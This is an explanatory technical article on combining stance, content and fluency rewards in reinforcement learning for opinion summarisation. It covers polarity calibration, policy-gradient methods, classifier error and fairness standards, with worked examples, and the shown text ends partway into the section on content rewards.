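# Combining content, fluency and stance rewards in reinforcement learning for text summarisation

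## What is a summariser trained to do, and why are several rewards used?

Automatic text summarisation turns a long text, or a collection of texts, into a short one that keeps the main points. Extractive summarisers copy sentences or phrases from the source, while abstractive summarisers write new text word by word and may use phrases that are not in the source. Opinion summarisation applies the same task to subjective material, such as customer reviews of one product or several newspapers' accounts of one political event. These sources disagree, so a good summary has to reflect the balance of opinion as well as the facts. If seven reviewers in ten like a pair of boots and three do not, a summary that mentions only the praise is misleading even when every sentence in it is true.

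Most abstractive summarisers learn by imitating human-written summaries. Reinforcement learning can then adjust them towards any quality that a program can score. *Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization* (Lei, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses it with three scores, for stance, content and fluency. Its aim is polarity calibration, which means making a summary about as positive (or, for political news, about as conservative) as its source. In machine learning, "calibration" more often refers to whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

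### Learning by imitation

In supervised training the summariser sees pairs: a source $x$ and a summary $y^*$ that a person wrote. The model works through the human summary from left to right, and at each position $t$ it gives a probability to every word that could come next. Training minimises

$$L_{ml} = -\sum_{t} \log p(y^*_t \mid y^*_1,\dots,y^*_{t-1},\, x).$$

Each term is a penalty that grows as the model's probability for the human's actual next word shrinks. Nothing else enters the sum.

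This training method has known weaknesses. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, describe exposure bias. During training the model always continues from correct human words, but in use it continues from its own, so its errors accumulate. They add that an article has many acceptable summaries, while the loss credits only one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out that the loss does not distinguish important errors, such as making up a fact, from unimportant ones, such as picking a different synonym.

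The loss also doesn't measure stance, because no term compares the attitude of the whole summary with that of the source. If the human wrote "some wearers report blisters" and the model prefers "few wearers report blisters", the loss reflects only the lower probability the model gave to "some". A model trained this way will pick up the tone typical of the human summaries in its training set, which may not suit the reviews it is summarising.

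ROUGE, the usual measure of summary quality, does not detect the problem either. It is a family of scores for the overlap between a machine summary and a human one. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. Papers normally report the F1 value, which averages precision (how much of the machine summary occurs in the human one) and recall (how much of the human summary occurs in the machine one), on a scale from 0 to 100. *Ranking Sentences for Extractive Summarization with Reinforcement Learning* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) uses ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 to assess informativeness and ROUGE-L to assess fluency.

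A made-up example shows how little a ROUGE score depends on stance. Suppose the human summary is "Comfortable and waterproof. Some wearers report blisters." The one-sided summary "Comfortable and waterproof. Most wearers love them" shares four of its seven words with the human summary, for a ROUGE-1 score of 57. The balanced summary "Dry, snug boots, though a few owners got blisters" shares only one word and scores about 13. Lei and colleagues point out more generally that a text giving only the majority opinion can still earn a high ROUGE score.

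Measuring stance therefore takes a separate instrument. Lei and colleagues use a classifier that outputs a polarity score, the probability from 0 to 1 that a text is positive (or conservative). The polarity distance is the absolute difference between the score of the source and the score of its summary. Over $N$ sources, with $p$ for the polarity score and $\hat y_i$ for the machine's summary of source $x_i$, there are two standard ways to average the distances, the mean absolute error and the root mean squared error:

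$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |p(\hat y_i)-p(x_i)|, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(p(\hat y_i)-p(x_i)\big)^2}.$$

RMSE squares each miss, so large misses get more weight than they do in MAE. Two summaries that miss by 0.1 and 0.3 have an MAE of 0.20 and an RMSE of 0.22. Neither measure shows the direction of a miss.

### Do summarisers exaggerate the majority?

Lei and colleagues based the stance reward on a pattern they saw in scatter plots of products from AmaSum, a dataset that pairs up to 100 Amazon reviews per product with summaries from professional review websites. Each point is one product, with the polarity of its reviews on the horizontal axis and the polarity of its summary on the vertical, so a perfectly matched summary lies on the diagonal. Summaries from CopyCat, an abstractive model from 2020, were far too positive where most customers were positive, and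 they left out the minority's complaints. Human summaries were closer to the diagonal. The mean absolute error (MAE) was 0.2907 for CopyCat and 0.1409 for the human summaries. It was 0.1749 for GPT-4 when simply asked to summarise, and 0.1782 for flan-T5-large, a mid-sized open model that Lei and colleagues trained by imitation as their starting point.

For example, the customer reviews of one pair of hiking boots averaged 0.7225. The imitation-trained model's summary praised the fit, arch support, waterproofing and weight, mentioned no faults, and scored 0.9825. Lei and colleagues' best guess is that models trained on mostly positive text develop a bias towards the positive majority.

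This result calls for some care, partly because the human summaries in AmaSum consist of a verdict, a list of pros and a list of cons, a format that guarantees some criticism. A scatter plot also can't establish Lei and colleagues' claim that humans "consciously" keep to the polarity of the input. Models can be too negative as well. For the same boots, ChatGPT wrote a long list of complaints about glue, laces, stitching and blisters, and its summary scored 0.5598, well below the reviews. On political news, the gap between the imitation-trained model and the expert-written summaries is small, with MAEs of 0.1613 and 0.1517, although GPT-4 did worse at 0.2133.

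*Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (DeYoung, 2023) describes the failure differently. The outputs of summarisers, including GPT-4, changed too little when the ratio of positive to negative reviews changed, and too much when only the order of the reviews changed. If nearly every product in a dataset has mostly positive reviews, a model that always writes positive summaries will look like one that amplifies the majority. For products that most customers dislike, amplification would make summaries too harsh, whereas insensitivity to the ratio would make them too kind. Lei and colleagues report both overly positive and overly negative summaries, which favours amplification, but the evidence on disliked products is more limited.

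Later models have the problem too, in a milder form. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on summarising public opinion. In one part, the models summarised 1,000 Americans' views on tariffs, and a judge model trained on human ratings scored how well each summary represented each person, from 0 to 1. Every model's summaries scored lower for people who thought most of the country disagreed with them, by up to 0.08. On an open-ended question about how AI changes life, the gap was about 0.02. Both gaps are small, but randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain them. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) also treats overweighting of majority views as a continuing problem, at least when nobody controls the mix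 of opinions given to the model.

### Reinforcement learning for text

If imitation does not control stance, the natural alternative is to score stance directly and train the model on that score. But the score applies to a finished summary, which is a series of discrete choices, so gradients cannot pass from the score back to the model's parameters. Reinforcement learning gets around this by trial and error.

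The summariser, now called the policy and written $\pi_\theta$, takes a source $x$ and samples a summary $\hat y$, drawing each word from the probabilities it computes. A scoring program gives $\hat y$ a number, the reward $R(\hat y)$. Training then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make $\hat y$ more probable if the reward was high and less probable if it was low. Repeating this over many sources raises the average reward.

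The mathematics is short. The quantity to raise is the expected reward $J(\theta) = \sum_{\hat y} \pi_\theta(\hat y\mid x)\,R(\hat y)$. Nobody can sum over all possible summaries, but the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$ turns the gradient into an average over the policy's own samples:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(\hat y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\hat y \mid x)\big].$$

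The policy gradient is an expectation over possible summaries, but in practice it can be estimated from a single sampled summary per source, as in the work of Narayan and colleagues. The reward only has to be computable, so a classifier's output can be used just as ROUGE can. The estimate is noisy because every word in a summary receives the same credit, including the good words in a bad summary.

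A baseline removes some of that noise. Suppose rewards always fall between 0.6 and 0.8. The formula as written raises the probability of every sampled summary, only by different amounts. Subtracting a typical reward $b$, say 0.7, changes this:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(\hat y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\hat y \mid x)\big].$$

Now the 0.6 summary becomes less probable and the 0.8 summary more probable. Subtracting $b$ does not change the average gradient, because the probabilities of all summaries sum to one and $\nabla \log \pi$ therefore averages to zero. The difference $R(\hat y) - b$ is called the advantage. Paulus and colleagues set $b$ to the reward of the summary that the same model writes when it always takes its most probable next word. A sampled summary then becomes more probable only if its reward is higher than that summary's.

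The other standard safeguard is the KL penalty. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences (2019)* is an early example of its use with language models, and Stiennon and colleagues applied it to a summariser by replacing the reward $r(x,y)$ with

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the reference model, is a frozen copy of the summariser from before reinforcement learning. If the policy has come to find a summary ten times as probable as the reference model does, the charge is $\beta \log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$. On average over the policy's samples the log ratio equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the charge: it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps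 the summaries similar to those on which the reward model learned to judge. When they weakened the penalty far enough, human approval fell while the predicted reward kept climbing, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preference. The objective that Lei and colleagues write down has neither a baseline nor a KL penalty, so in their system readable language presumably depends more heavily on the fluency reward.

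Three methods build on these parts, and the names recur throughout the literature.

The plain policy gradient uses each batch of sampled summaries for one update and then discards it. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) takes several update steps from the same batch, and multiplies each word's advantage by the ratio of the word's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. Once that ratio leaves a narrow band around 1 in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further brings no gain. This makes training more stable by limiting how far a single batch can pull the policy. PPO computes the advantages using a critic, a second network that estimates the eventual reward from an unfinished text. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* that the critic roughly doubles memory and computation.

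Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) removes the critic. The policy writes a group of $G$ summaries of the same source, and each summary's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation: $\hat A_i = (R_i - \mu_G)/\sigma_G$. Four summaries with rewards of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 would give the same advantages because the division removes the scale of the rewards, which matters when several rewards are summed. GRPO keeps PPO's ratio, band and KL penalty, and every word in a summary gets that summary's advantage.

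Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without sampling and without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same goal of high reward with a KL penalty, and show that the best policy for any reward can be written down exactly. Turning that formula around expresses the reward through the policy. Up to a constant that is the same for every summary of one source, the reward of a summary $y$ is a score $s(y)$: $\beta$ times the logarithm of how many times more probable the policy finds $y$ than the reference model does. The constant cancels when two summaries of the same source are compared, so pairs of summaries, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, can train the policy directly by minimising

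$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each step raises the preferred summary and lowers the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO beat the human-written summaries about 61% of the time and PPO 57%. To teach stance this way, somebody has to supply pairs in which the better-balanced summary is the winner.

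### Why one reward was not enough

Researchers trained summarisers with ROUGE as a reward before anyone used stance, and early work tested the effect of using it alone. Paulus and colleagues compared three versions of one model on CNN and Daily Mail articles: one trained only by imitation, one trained by reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the only reward, and one trained with a mixture of the two. For 100 test articles, five people rated each summary's readability and relevance from 1 to 10.

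| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE scores wrote the worst summaries. Its summary of an article about the Bahrain Grand Prix had a ROUGE-1 of 50.00, against 41.58 for imitation, but ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has." and "In 11 races." Fragments like these can still add matching words. The model produced them even though its reward was ROUGE-L, the variant meant to reflect fluency. The relevance column is at least as important, because ROUGE is supposed to measure content, yet people found less of the important content in the summaries with the highest ROUGE scores.

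The remedy was to keep the imitation loss alongside the reward: $L = \gamma L_{rl} + (1-\gamma) L_{ml}$. Paulus and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.9984, a value so close to 1 mainly because it compensates for the different sizes of the two losses. They reasoned that the imitation loss, which is in effect a language model, would pull the output back towards natural sentences. Adding it lowered ROUGE-1 by about 1.3 points and raised readability by nearly three. Others adopted the same mixed loss, including Jiang and Bansal (2018) in *Closed-Book Training to Improve Summarization Encoder Memory*, who cite the high-reward but non-fluent summaries as their reason. Stiennon and colleagues found a similar problem with models far larger than the 2017 network. They generated many candidate summaries and kept the one with the best ROUGE score. As the number of candidates grew, quality peaked early, and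 at a much lower level than when a reward model trained on human judgements chose the summary.

The mixture protects fluency but still leaves ROUGE as the only measure of content, and ROUGE gives every word equal weight. In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) replaced it with two rewards. Their saliency reward, ROUGESal, is ROUGE with extra weight on important words, as predicted by a classifier trained on the answers in a reading-comprehension dataset. For their entailment reward, another classifier estimates the probability that each sentence of the machine summary follows logically from the human summary, and these probabilities are averaged. They multiplied the average by the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, because very short sentences otherwise scored misleadingly well.

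Pasunuru and Bansal alternated between the saliency and entailment rewards so that they didn't have to find the right scale and weight for adding them together. The model trained with the saliency reward on one small batch of articles and the entailment reward on the next. Each reward had its own baseline, and the imitation loss stayed in throughout. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, ROUGE-1 was 39.41 with imitation, 39.99 with a plain ROUGE reward and 40.43 with the alternating pair. On a second news dataset that the model had never trained on, the scores were 35.50, 35.97 and 38.95. In 100 comparisons with an earlier imitation-trained system, people preferred the two-reward summaries for relevance by 55 to 34 and for readability by 54 to 33, with the rest tied.

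It is less clear how much of that is due to having two rewards. Saliency alone reached a ROUGE-1 of 40.36, and adding entailment raised it by 0.07. On METEOR, an overlap score that also credits synonyms and word stems, entailment alone did slightly better than the pair, at 20.15 against 20.02. The human comparison didn't include a single-reward model. The results do support the more modest conclusion that a second reward can be added without visibly damaging the first.

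None of these rewards would penalise a one-sided summary of mixed reviews. Its sentences can contain the salient words, read well, and each follow from what the human wrote, since leaving out the complaints contradicts nothing. Lei and colleagues therefore added a reward for stance alongside rewards for content and fluency.

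## How is stance turned into a reward?

A stance reward needs a target, and researchers have set it in two ways. In style transfer, the task of rewriting a text in another style while keeping its meaning, somebody chooses the target in advance, such as a more formal style or the tone of a five-star review. Polarity calibration takes the target from the source. Both rewards can use the same classifier, but they train different behaviour.

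### Pushing a text towards a chosen attribute

The simplest choice is to use the attribute score itself as the reward, so that more of the attribute always earns more. Chawla, Srinivasan and Chhaya (2019), in *Generating Formality-tuned Summaries Using Input-dependent Rewards*, trained a summariser this way. They gave each word $w$ a formality score $L(w)$, positive for formal words and negative for informal ones, and scored a whole summary by

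$$F(y) = \frac{\sum_{w \in y} |L(w)|\,L(w)}{\sum_{w \in y} |L(w)|},$$

in which strongly formal or informal words count most. The reward was $F(y)$ if the human summary of the article was formal, $-F(y)$ if it was informal, and zero if it was neutral. Markers at both ends of the article indicated which case applied, so a user could later choose the markers and get either style from one model.

Average formality was −0.525 for an ordinary summariser, −0.052 for the new model's formal summaries and −0.727 for its informal ones. ROUGE-1 fell from 26.96 to 24.80 for the formal summaries and 23.02 for the informal ones. More than half of the change in style came from two steps after generation, in which the system chose among candidate summaries by formality and swapped words using a list. Without those steps, the formal and informal summaries averaged −0.399 and −0.603.

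A reward like this has no stopping point. Applied to sentiment, it would train every product summary towards unbroken praise, which is the fault that polarity calibration is meant to cure. Gu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity*, reward a requested level instead, such as one of five star ratings for a restaurant review. Where the scorer outputs a number $\hat s$ and the requested level is $s^*$, their reward has the shape of a bell curve:

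$$R = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\hat s - s^*)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The readability reward equals 1 at the requested level and falls off on both sides, at a rate set by $\sigma$. The star-rating reward is the probability that a classifier gives to the requested rating, so it ignores the order of the ratings. If the request is for five stars, a text that the classifier rates 10% likely to be five-star and 90% likely to be four-star earns 0.1, the same as a text it rates 10% likely to be five-star and 90% likely to be one-star.

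Gu and colleagues add a reward for vocabulary typical of the requested level and another for keeping the meaning. Their model's average deviation from the target readability was up to 64% smaller than that of the baselines, which included GPT-4o-mini with a plain instruction.

The chosen target can also be the middle of the scale. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Political Bias in Language Models Through Reinforced Calibration*, used such a reward to reduce political bias in GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that continues whatever text it is given. A classifier estimates the probability $p$ that the text so far is conservative, and the reward is

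$$r = -\log \max(p,\, 1-p).$$

This is the usual classification loss, except that training maximises it. It peaks at 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and drops to 0.05 when $p$ is 0.95 or 0.05. An automatically adjusted KL penalty kept the output close to that of the original GPT-2.

Liu and colleagues measured the result by comparing whole sets of texts. For example, they generated continuations of prompts about immigration and computed the distance between the distribution of classifier scores for those texts and the distribution for all topics together. Averaged over prompts about topics, places and people's names, this distance fell from 1.313 to 0.339. However, it measures only how similar the scores are across prompts, so a model that wrote equally liberal text on every topic would score zero.

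Human readers noticed a smaller change. In a study with 170 participants, the average bias rating fell from 4.72 to 4.25 on a scale from 1 to 7. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, more than doubled from 28.72 to 62.45. This doesn't necessarily mean the text became less fluent, because the models that computed perplexity were trained only on the original GPT-2's output and would give any departure from it a higher score. Readers rated the new text as more readable, at 4.93 against 4.33.

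A fixed neutral target makes sense for GPT-2 because a prompt such as "I am from Texas. I think" contains no opinion to preserve. But customer reviews contain opinions, and a neutral summary would misreport them if nearly every reviewer liked the product.

### Matching the source

Lei and colleagues therefore reward closeness to the source. The reward is minus the polarity distance:

$$R_P(x,\hat y) = -\,|p(\hat y) - p(x)|.$$

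The reward is 0 for a perfect match and −1 for the worst possible mismatch. The hiking-boot reviews averaged 0.7225, so the imitation-trained model's glowing summary, which scored 0.9825, receives −0.26. ChatGPT's summary, which begins with praise and then lists complaints, scored 0.5598 and receives −0.16. A reward for positivity would favour the first summary, and the second would score close to the maximum under a reward for neutrality. The matching reward penalises both, the first for being more positive than the reviews and the second for being less positive.

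The absolute difference has a constant slope, so moving 0.1 closer to the target raises the reward by 0.1 from any distance. With a bell curve whose $\sigma$ is 0.1, a summary that misses by 0.4 gets a reward of 0.0003 and one that misses by 0.3 gets 0.011, so a badly matched summariser would get almost no signal that it was improving. The drawback of the constant slope is that the reward still penalises misses smaller than the classifier's own error. *Generating Query-Relevant Document Summaries via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same negative absolute difference as a reward, optimised with GRPO, for product summaries whose relevance to a search query should match a known label.

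Lei and colleagues built two stance scorers by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to classify text. For product reviews, they trained it on Amazon reviews to label sentences as positive or negative, and it reached an F1 score of 0.90. The polarity score of a source or summary is the average over all its sentences.

The classifier for political news labels an article liberal or conservative. It was trained on articles from AllSides, a website that rates the political leaning of news stories, and its F1 was 0.89. The source consists of several articles about one event, and its score is the average of their scores. The summary is scored as one text.

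Averaging over sentences makes the target a share of sentences, which may differ from the share of customers. A customer who writes ten sentences counts ten times as much as one who writes "Great boots." If unhappy customers write longer reviews, the target will be more negative than customers are overall. All sentences also count equally, so a complaint about the colour of the laces counts as much as a report that the sole came off.

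### When the averages match and the opinions don't

An average can hide a lot. Suppose a source has ten sentences, seven of praise that score 0.95 and three complaints that score 0.05. Its polarity score is

$$\frac{7 \times 0.95 + 3 \times 0.05}{10} = 0.68.$$

Suppose there are three possible summaries, each three sentences long. Summary X has two sentences of praise and one complaint, all taken from the source. Summary Y has three lukewarm sentences, such as "decent boots for the money", each scoring 0.68, and contains no complaint. Summary Z has the same scores as X, but its complaint that the boots leak is invented, since the customers wrote about blisters.

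| Summary | Sentence scores | Mean | Polarity distance | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: praise and a real complaint | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Y: lukewarm throughout | 0.68, 0.68, 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Z: praise and an invented complaint | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Y gets the highest stance reward, although no customer in the source held a lukewarm opinion and Y doesn't mention the blisters. X and Z get equal, lower rewards. A policy that learned to write like Y would be reward hacking, or raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure. Lukewarm writing is a plausible outcome, since *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) reports 30–40% lower sentiment variance in summaries from models trained on human feedback.

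Comparing the whole distribution of sentence scores catches Y. The earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, treats one distribution as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape it into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance. For scores between 0 and 1 it equals the area between the two cumulative distributions:

$$W(P,Q) = \int_0^1 |F_P(t) - F_Q(t)|\,dt,$$

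where $F_P(t)$ is the fraction of scores in $P$ that are at most $t$. In the source, 30% of the earth lies at 0.05 and 70% at 0.95. In X the split is one third to two thirds, so it is enough to move one thirtieth of the earth over a distance of 0.9, which takes 0.03. To get from the source to Y, the 30% has to move up by 0.63 and the 70% down by 0.27. Each move costs 0.189, for a total of about 0.38.

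The two moves cancel out in the mean, so the polarity distance is zero. The earth mover's distance is never smaller than the difference between the means, and equals it when all the earth moves in the same direction, as it does for X. Liu and colleagues used a distance from this family to evaluate their model, but their reward scored one text at a time.

Replacing the polarity distance with the earth mover's distance would not separate X from Z, because the earth mover's distance also uses only sentiment scores. The content reward would still have to catch invented complaints. The change would also penalise some good summaries. The single sentence "Most wearers love them, but a few got blisters" might score about 0.68, which would give it an earth mover's distance of 0.38, as bad as Y's. A summariser trained on this measure would learn to put praise and complaints in separate sentences.

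### What does a score near 0.5 mean?

A mid-scale polarity score can come from a balanced text, which gives both sides, or from a neutral text, which gives neither. It can also come from a text whose attitude the classifier cannot identify. A two-class classifier has to divide 100% of the probability between positive and negative, so it gives "the boots come in brown" some probability of being positive, even though the sentence expresses no opinion.

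Stance labels can also be ambiguous. In *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2018) studied 2,120 tweets about the 2016 US presidential election. Their "neutral" class of 153 tweets includes both tweets that take no side and tweets that attack both candidates. A summary of the second kind of tweet should be strongly worded.

For product reviews, averaging over sentences reduces the problem. A summary such as X has a middling average even though the classifier is confident about each sentence. The political scorer gives the whole summary a single score, so it lacks this safeguard. Suppose three source articles score 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.50, so the summary earns the full reward when the classifier is completely unsure whether it is liberal or conservative. This might happen if the summary presents both sides' arguments, or if it gives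 only the date of the vote and the final count.

The earth mover's distance does not help here, because the distance from those three scores to a single score of 0.50 is 0.30, whichever of the two texts has the 0.50. Scoring the summary sentence by sentence would give more detail, but *Detecting Media Bias in News Articles using Gaussian Bias Distributions* (2020) points out that the slant of single news sentences is difficult to predict without background knowledge of the event and the people in it.

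Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, address evasive answers directly. They trained the open model Qwen3-14B to answer political questions even-handedly. For each topic, they generated one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer as fixed points of comparison. A judge model then placed each new answer on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and the reward was highest at 3.

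On its own, that reward would favour hedging and refusals. The judge also rates how helpful the answer is, and the system multiplies the two rewards, so a broken answer gets nothing and a noncommittal one gets little, however balanced it is. Training also included other prompts with a reward for helpfulness only. Phan and colleagues' measure of even-handed rhetoric rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and their measure of helpfulness rose from 51.6% to 95.1%.

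They were training a model to answer questions, with no source to match, so their midpoint can't be used for summaries. The second check can be used, by making a summariser's stance reward depend on whether the summary states at least one actual point from each camp. This would rule out both Y and the article about the vote count.

### Errors in the classifier

The policy learns to match the classifier's scores, which contain errors. Random errors affect the summary's score more than the source's, because a source may have hundreds of sentences, so occasional mistakes average out. In a three-sentence summary, misreading one sentence of praise as a complaint changes the score by 0.3, which is more than the imitation-trained summariser's average polarity distance of 0.18 on these reviews.

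Systematic errors have a different effect. Suppose the classifier's score is too high by $b_x$ on sources and by $b_y$ on summaries. The reward then peaks when

$$\text{true polarity of summary} = \text{true polarity of source} + b_x - b_y.$$

If the two errors are equal, they cancel, which is an advantage of matching over using a fixed target. But customers and summarisers write differently, so the errors may not be equal. A classifier trained on customers' complaints might give "some wearers report blisters" a score of 0.30 because it is calm, whereas the angry original would get 0.05. Summary X would then score 0.73 and look too positive, and the policy could raise its reward by making the complaint harsher than the customers did.

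The political classifier is more questionable. It was trained on AllSides data collected for *We Can Detect Your Bias* (Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2020), which consists of 34,737 articles from 73 outlets, each labelled left, centre or right. Because an outlet's articles nearly always share its label, a classifier can do well by recognising the outlet. Baly and colleagues deleted the names of authors and outlets, then tested BERT, a model closely related to RoBERTa, twice on the same 1,200 articles. Its F1, averaged over the three labels, was 80.19 out of 100 when its training data included other articles from the same outlets, but only 35.53 when the outlets were new to it. In the second test its accuracy was 37%, lower than the 42% it would have got by always guessing the most common label.

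In another test, BERT identified an article's outlet from among 73 with 80% accuracy. The best text-only training method raised F1 on unfamiliar outlets to 48.26.

Lei and colleagues report an F1 of 0.89 for their political classifier, but if their test articles came from outlets that were also in the training data, some of that figure reflects recognition of house style. The articles to be summarised come from AllSides too, so the source score may be fairly accurate. The score for a machine-written summary could be much less reliable, because the summary has no house style. The classifier also has no output for the centre, the label on 28% of the AllSides articles. Baly and colleagues stress that this label means a centrist leaning rather than no leaning, and that the division into left, centre and right does not carry over neatly between countries.

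Evaluating with a different classifier from the one that gives the reward is a partial safeguard. Lei and colleagues reported polarity distances based on the same kind of score that they rewarded, but added a human evaluation. Liu and colleagues trained a second classifier for evaluation, but used the same news articles, labelled by outlet, so both classifiers may have learned the same shortcut. Phan and colleagues used models from two companies, Gemini 3.1 Pro for the rewards and GPT-5.5 for the evaluation.

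### Should a summary be proportional at all?

Even if the classifier were perfect, the target could still be wrong. Lei and colleagues hold that a summary should present majority and minority opinions in proportion. This makes sense for product reviews, because a shopper wants to know how likely a pair of boots is to disappoint, and the share of unhappy customers is the best available estimate. If 95 reviewers in 100 are satisfied, a summary that gives half its space to the other five makes a good product look controversial.

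The argument is weaker for political news, because the proportions in the source depend on who assembled it. Adding a second conservative article to a set of three shifts the target to the right, even though nothing about the event or public opinion has changed. Giving each side equal space avoids this problem, but somebody must decide what counts as a side, and a fringe view gets as much room as a common one. Dash and colleagues discuss both standards, and a third that only rules out selecting one group's posts at a much lower rate than another's. They don't declare any of the three correct.

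Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, object to proportional representation and name Lei and colleagues' method among those that rely on it. They argue that summaries shouldn't reproduce the repetition found in reviews. In their example, 67% of the reviews are positive and mostly discuss the same two topics, while the 33% that are negative are spread evenly over four topics. To keep the proportions, a summary has to repeat the same positive point. They also argue that modern summarisers can convey a proportion in one sentence, using words like "most" or "a few", without giving each opinion a proportional amount of space.

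Their alternative, Equal Coverage, counts documents instead of summary sentences. A summary sentence covers a review if the review implies it, as judged by an entailment model. The coverage probability $c_k$ of a group $k$, such as the negative reviews, is the chance that a random review from the group implies a random sentence of the summary. With $c$ for the same probability over all reviews and $K$ for the number of groups, the measure is

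$$EC = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |c - c_k|,$$

and lower is fairer.

$EC$ and polarity distance can rank summaries in opposite orders, as the earlier example shows. Suppose the ten source sentences are ten short reviews, seven saying "comfortable and dry" and three saying "gave me blisters". Summary X states that the boots are comfortable, that they keep feet dry, and that they can cause blisters. A positive review implies two of these three sentences and a negative review implies one, so the coverage probabilities are 0.67 and 0.33, and $EC$ is 0.17. Without the sentence about dry feet, each kind of review implies one of the two remaining sentences, and $EC$ falls to zero, its best value. But the shorter summary has a mean polarity of 0.50, which increases the polarity distance from 0.03 to 0.18.

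To settle such disagreements, Li and colleagues picked 25 summaries of Amazon reviews on which Equal Coverage and a measure of proportional representation gave different results, and had three people rate each summary as fair or as leaning one way. The ratings matched Equal Coverage in 17 cases and proportional representation in 8. This gives Equal Coverage some support, but the sample is small and the instructions may have favoured it. The raters first had to list every unique opinion in the reviews, which draws attention to coverage and away from how many people held each opinion.

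Training a model on one measure may do little to improve its score on another. Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025) tested a policy-gradient baseline modelled on Lei and colleagues' method in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*. On three datasets, it improved Llama 3.1's average Equal Coverage score (multiplied by 100) only from 5.14 to 5.07, while their own method reached 4.53. Their method creates several summaries of the same documents by leaving out a few documents from an over- or under-represented group. It then uses the fairest and least fair summaries, as measured by Equal Coverage, as a preference pair for a variant of DPO. The comparison somewhat favours their method because it was trained on pairs chosen by the same measure.

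Equal Coverage can still miss a rare but important opinion, because it averages within each group. A stricter standard would require every distinct view to appear. This might be useful for the tweets that Dash and colleagues collected about the allergy drug Claritin, in which women reported serious side effects, including heart palpitations and shortness of breath, and men did not. Women wrote 62% of the 4,037 tweets, but a summary could quote women and men in exact proportion and still leave out the palpitations if it drew on the women's other tweets. For a medicine, that omission matters more than the overall tone. For a hundred boot reviews, however, including every distinct view would make the summary too long, and it would list one customer's dislike of the laces alongside a fault that thirty people reported.

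Careful wording can satisfy several of these standards at once. The summary "Most wearers find them comfortable. A few get bad blisters." gives each side one sentence, covers both kinds of review and states the proportions. Lei and colleagues' scorer would probably rate the first sentence close to 1 and the second close to 0, so the average would be about 0.5, a distance of 0.18 from the source. The words "most" and "a few", which convey the balance, would have little effect on the reward.

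## How is content preservation turned into a reward?

The stance reward gives a real complaint and an invented one the same score if both are equally negative, so a separate reward is needed for content. Lei and colleagues use similarity, a score for how close the summary is in meaning to the reviews. It is quick to compute and needs no human-written summary. But it does not measure faithfulness, which requires the source to support everything the summary states.

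### A similarity score trained on short sentences

Lei and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on the STS Benchmark (STS-B), a set of English sentence pairs that people rated for similarity of meaning. The model takes the source and summary together as input and predicts a rating from 0 to 5, which Lei and colleagues rescale to between 0 and 1. On sentence pairs not used in training, its predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 with the human ratings, where 1 would be perfect linear agreement.

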